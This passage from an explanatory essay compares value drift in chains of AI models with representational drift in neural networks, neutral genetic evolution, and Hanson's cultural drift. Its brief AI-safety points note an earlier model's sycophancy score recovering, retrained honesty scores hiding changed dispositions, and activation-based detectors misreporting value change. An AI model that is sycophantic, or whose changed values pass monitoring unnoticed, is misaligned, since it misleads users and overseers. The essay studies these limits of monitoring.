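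*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) derives the same behaviour in a model of the olfactory system. Training continues after the network has learned its task, and randomness in the training examples moves the network among equally good solutions in a pure random walk, with no measurable change in performance.

The speed of this walk depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. According to *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025), the walk's variance grows with the square of the learning rate if noise acts directly along the set of solutions. The variance grows with the cube if noise only pushes the network off that set and correcting the monitored directions helps cause the drift in the others. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the variance per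 step to a quarter in the first case and an eighth in the second.

Similar drift occurs in a real language model. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed OpenCoder-1.5B through about two trillion tokens (word fragments) of training. For each of 169 elements of the Python programming language, such as the keyword "for", Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly. For 16 of these elements, the grammar dictates what comes next at some point, and the model's error at most of those points stopped falling within the first 4% of training. But the sets of neurons for all 169 elements were still changing at the end of training. Only 14% of the neurons in a typical early set were still among the element's strongest responders by then, and removing the early set did not clearly do more damage than removing random neurons.

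This walk was also constrained. 57% of the neurons that left a set later came back, compared with 17% of similar neurons that had not just left. In the one layer where Wilam measured the weights, they moved about 65% as far as a free random walk would over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in training, and 30% as far late in training.

The earlier model's activations kept moving while its sycophancy score recovered. Wilam's results make a harmless explanation for this more plausible, but Wilam measured only how well a model predicts code, not its values.

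### Genetic change that selection doesn't oppose

In the 1960s the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed the *neutral theory* of molecular evolution. According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, the theory is that most genetic variation within species, and most fixed differences between them, do not affect fitness, which is an organism's success in surviving and reproducing. Natural selection does not act on such variants. They become more or less common by chance because each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's genes, just as each model in the simulated chains learned from a random sample of its predecessor's output.

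The theory predicts how fast neutral changes build up. Suppose a population carries N copies of a gene, and each copy has a chance u of a neutral mutation per generation. About Nu new mutations then appear in each generation. Since no copy has an advantage, each mutation has a 1/N chance of eventually replacing all the other versions. The number that do so per generation is therefore Nu × 1/N, or u. A larger population makes each mutation less likely to take over but produces proportionally more of them, so population size does not affect the rate of neutral change.

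Galtier (2024) concludes in *Half a Century of Controversy* that the evidence has refuted the claim that most observable changes are neutral, but has confirmed that chance is important in protein evolution. Estimates of the share of protein changes that selection favoured range from almost zero to about 90%, depending on the species, genes and method.

Many mutations are only slightly harmful. In small populations, chance can outweigh the weak selection against them, so they spread more often than in large populations. A gene's protection therefore depends on how strong selection is relative to the noise, as with the weak restoring forces considered earlier.

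Galtier also describes compensatory changes, in which one mutation damages a protein's function and a later one restores it without returning the gene to its original sequence. Retraining B until its honesty score matches A's could likewise restore the score through a different combination of dispositions.

A consistent direction of change doesn't prove selection. When cells copy and recombine DNA, a process called GC-biased gene conversion passes on the letters G and C more often than A and T, whether or not this helps the organism. The result looks so much like selection that biologists once proposed it was an adaptation to warm blood. In the argument about AI, this corresponds to a bias in the handoff itself.

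### Telling a free walk from one with a pull

Biologists also ask whether visible traits, such as body size, wander freely or stay near some optimum. They model free wandering as Brownian motion and add a pull to get the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, the continuous-time version of the earlier equation for partial correction:

dX = −α(X − μ)dt + σdW

Here X is the trait, μ is the optimum, α is the strength of the pull and σdW is the random step. If α is zero, only Brownian motion is left. The strength of the pull is easier to picture as a half-life, the time it takes to halve the expected distance from the optimum.

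Since the ancestors are usually missing, biologists compare living species whose family tree they know. Under Brownian motion, the average squared difference between two species grows in proportion to the time since they split, but with a pull it levels off. If the half-life is 10 million years, the average squared difference reaches 75% of its ceiling 10 million years after the split and 94% after 20 million. Researchers fit both models to all the species together and test whether the pull improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

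The results conflict, even for the same kind of trait. In African cichlid fishes, *Ancestral splice variation is a key substrate for rapid diversification* (2026) found that a pull fitted the activity of 90% to 92% of genes and gene variants. In *Heliconius* butterflies, *Drift and Directional Selection Are the Evolutionary Forces Driving Gene Expression Divergence* found that Brownian motion fitted gene activity better in 99.7% of cases. In 14 species of fruit fly, *Comparative transcriptomics across 14 Drosophila species reveals signatures of longevity* reports that differences in gene activity level off with time, as a pull predicts. *Reconstructed evolutionary patterns for crocodile-line archosaurs* also found a pull on body size in crocodiles and their extinct relatives, with a half-life of 43 million years in a history of about 250 million.

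Part of the conflict may come from the method. Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models*, simulated Brownian motion on family trees of 25 species and found that a standard test wrongly indicated a pull in 9% to 19% of cases, instead of the expected 5% or so. Small measurement errors can also look like a pull, because an error in measuring one species doesn't affect its close relatives. Like a pull, it makes related species look less alike than their shared history would suggest.

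Tests on small samples can also miss a real pull. In *On the Number of Species Required to Detect Stabilizing Selection*, Du, Lichilín and colleagues (2026) simulated a strong pull, with a half-life one-tenth the age of the family tree. With 17 species, a fairly lenient test detected it more than 80% of the time, but also reported a pull in about 10% of the cases that had none. When the half-life was at least half the age of the tree, the pull was hard to distinguish from free drift even with 104 species. Du and colleagues advise caution about the result of the *Heliconius* study, which had five species.

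A laboratory with a single chain of thirty models would have the same difficulty. A half-life of fifteen handoffs corresponds to a correction of about 4.5% per handoff, which the laboratory probably couldn't distinguish from no correction. Failing to find a restoring force in such a chain would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

Finding a pull wouldn't show that values return to where they started, either. Biologists often describe the pull in these models as selection that keeps a trait at a fixed optimum, but Cooper and colleagues call this misleading. They say that across species, the process is more like a trait following a moving optimum.

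### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson, whose "On Value Drift" treated the history of values as a random walk, has since argued that human culture has lost much of its restoring force. In *Our Big Oops*, he says that cultures stay adaptive only if they have enough variety and selection among them to offset internal drift and changes in their environment. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease tested them often. When one drifted into harmful habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, in his account, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then a single global elite culture. Peace and wealth have weakened selection, while activists push for changes that mostly have nothing to do with adaptation.

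Hanson thinks competition still selects among technologies and business practices, because individual people and firms can try new ones on their own. Conformity makes it hard for anyone to depart from shared norms alone, so selection can act on norms only if whole cultures compete. This is close to the split between monitored and unmonitored dimensions, since technology visibly progresses while norms drift. His main evidence is falling fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stall, while small groups such as the Amish, who double every twenty years, come to dominate within a few centuries. At that rate a group grows about 33,000-fold in three hundred years.

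Hanson adds in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that modern cultures increasingly pass on abstract goals instead of specific rules. People have to infer these goals from others' behaviour, and they infer slightly different ones, so the copying is noisier. The noise would partly cancel if many people learned independently from many examples, but he thinks a few famous films, songs and events carry too much of the culture for that to happen. In the terms used for language models, abstract values have a larger error at each handoff, and shared sources make the errors correlated.

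Hanson's essay *High-Dimensional Foraging* is about searching a large space rather than failing to return through it. It imagines creatures that can't see far looking for scarce food in a universe of 10 to 1,000 dimensions. Those that wander alone are likely to starve. But ropes between them can be short even when they cross enormous volumes, because volume grows so quickly with distance in high dimensions. A ball has to be 100 times as wide to enclose a million times the volume in three dimensions, but only 15% wider in 100 dimensions. Creatures with plenty of food can therefore hire others to scout, and move along the ropes when a scout finds more.

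The scouts stand for subcultures that try different ways of life and stay in touch. If everyone joins the most successful one, nobody is exploring alternatives, and there is nowhere good to move when it starts to fail. One reader objects that societies rarely support such scouting, since they avoid risk, discount the future and favour their own group. Even if they did support it, the ropes would let a population move deliberately to a place that somebody has kept occupied, whereas the return in Pólya's theorem happens by chance.

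The most serious criticism of Hanson comes from *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which points out that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. The losses Hanson describes, such as less innovation and less liberty, are losses by the standards of the culture in decline, and the post asks why anyone needs a theory of cultural evolution to say that this would be bad. A commenter on the post, evidently Hanson, accepts that people should worry because they value things about their culture that a very different successor would discard, and adds that the fall of a global culture would probably do widespread damage.

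The critic seems right that "maladaptive" doesn't mean "bad". Hanson's theory can still explain why a culture might lose what its members value without anyone choosing that outcome. But under this theory selection is an unreliable remedy, because it preserves whatever helps a culture spread, which may not include liberty.

"Drift" is also probably not the right word for all of this. Hanson describes both random walks away from adaptive behaviour and a predictable return to human nature, or to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and travel and less religion and war. The predictable part is a bias, or a pull towards an anchor that older cultures had moved away from. The two parts are hard to separate in the historical record because a single global culture follows only one path, and a random walk can move steadily in one direction for a long time.

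### Where the comparisons break down

Drift in neural activity does not necessarily change what an animal wants. The mice in the maze still ran for the same reward after most of their location-tuned neurons had changed. For AI systems, this kind of drift may cause false alarms rather than hidden harm. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that a decoder fitted to a network's initial activity soon fails as the network drifts among solutions that compute the same function. If an evaluator fitted a detector to A's activations and then used it on D's, they could therefore report a change in values when only the internal representation of those values had changed.

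A neutral mutation by definition does not harm fitness, but a change that does not affect a test score can still harm people. Neutrality also depends on the environment. *Kimura's Theory of Non-Adaptive Radiation and Peto's Paradox* describes Kimura's later proposal that neutral variants accumulate while selection is relaxed, and that some become useful when the species enters a new environment. Others could presumably become harmful. Similarly, drift that is harmless in one system could become harmful in a more capable successor.

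A laboratory can keep A as a fixed reference, but culture has no agreed starting point. One of Hanson's readers asks whether people would be better off if their culture had frozen in 1500, and notes that most people of that time would have been horrified by women who vote and own land. Anyone who wants to undo cultural drift has to say which century's values to restore, and the drift has already shaped the people who answer.
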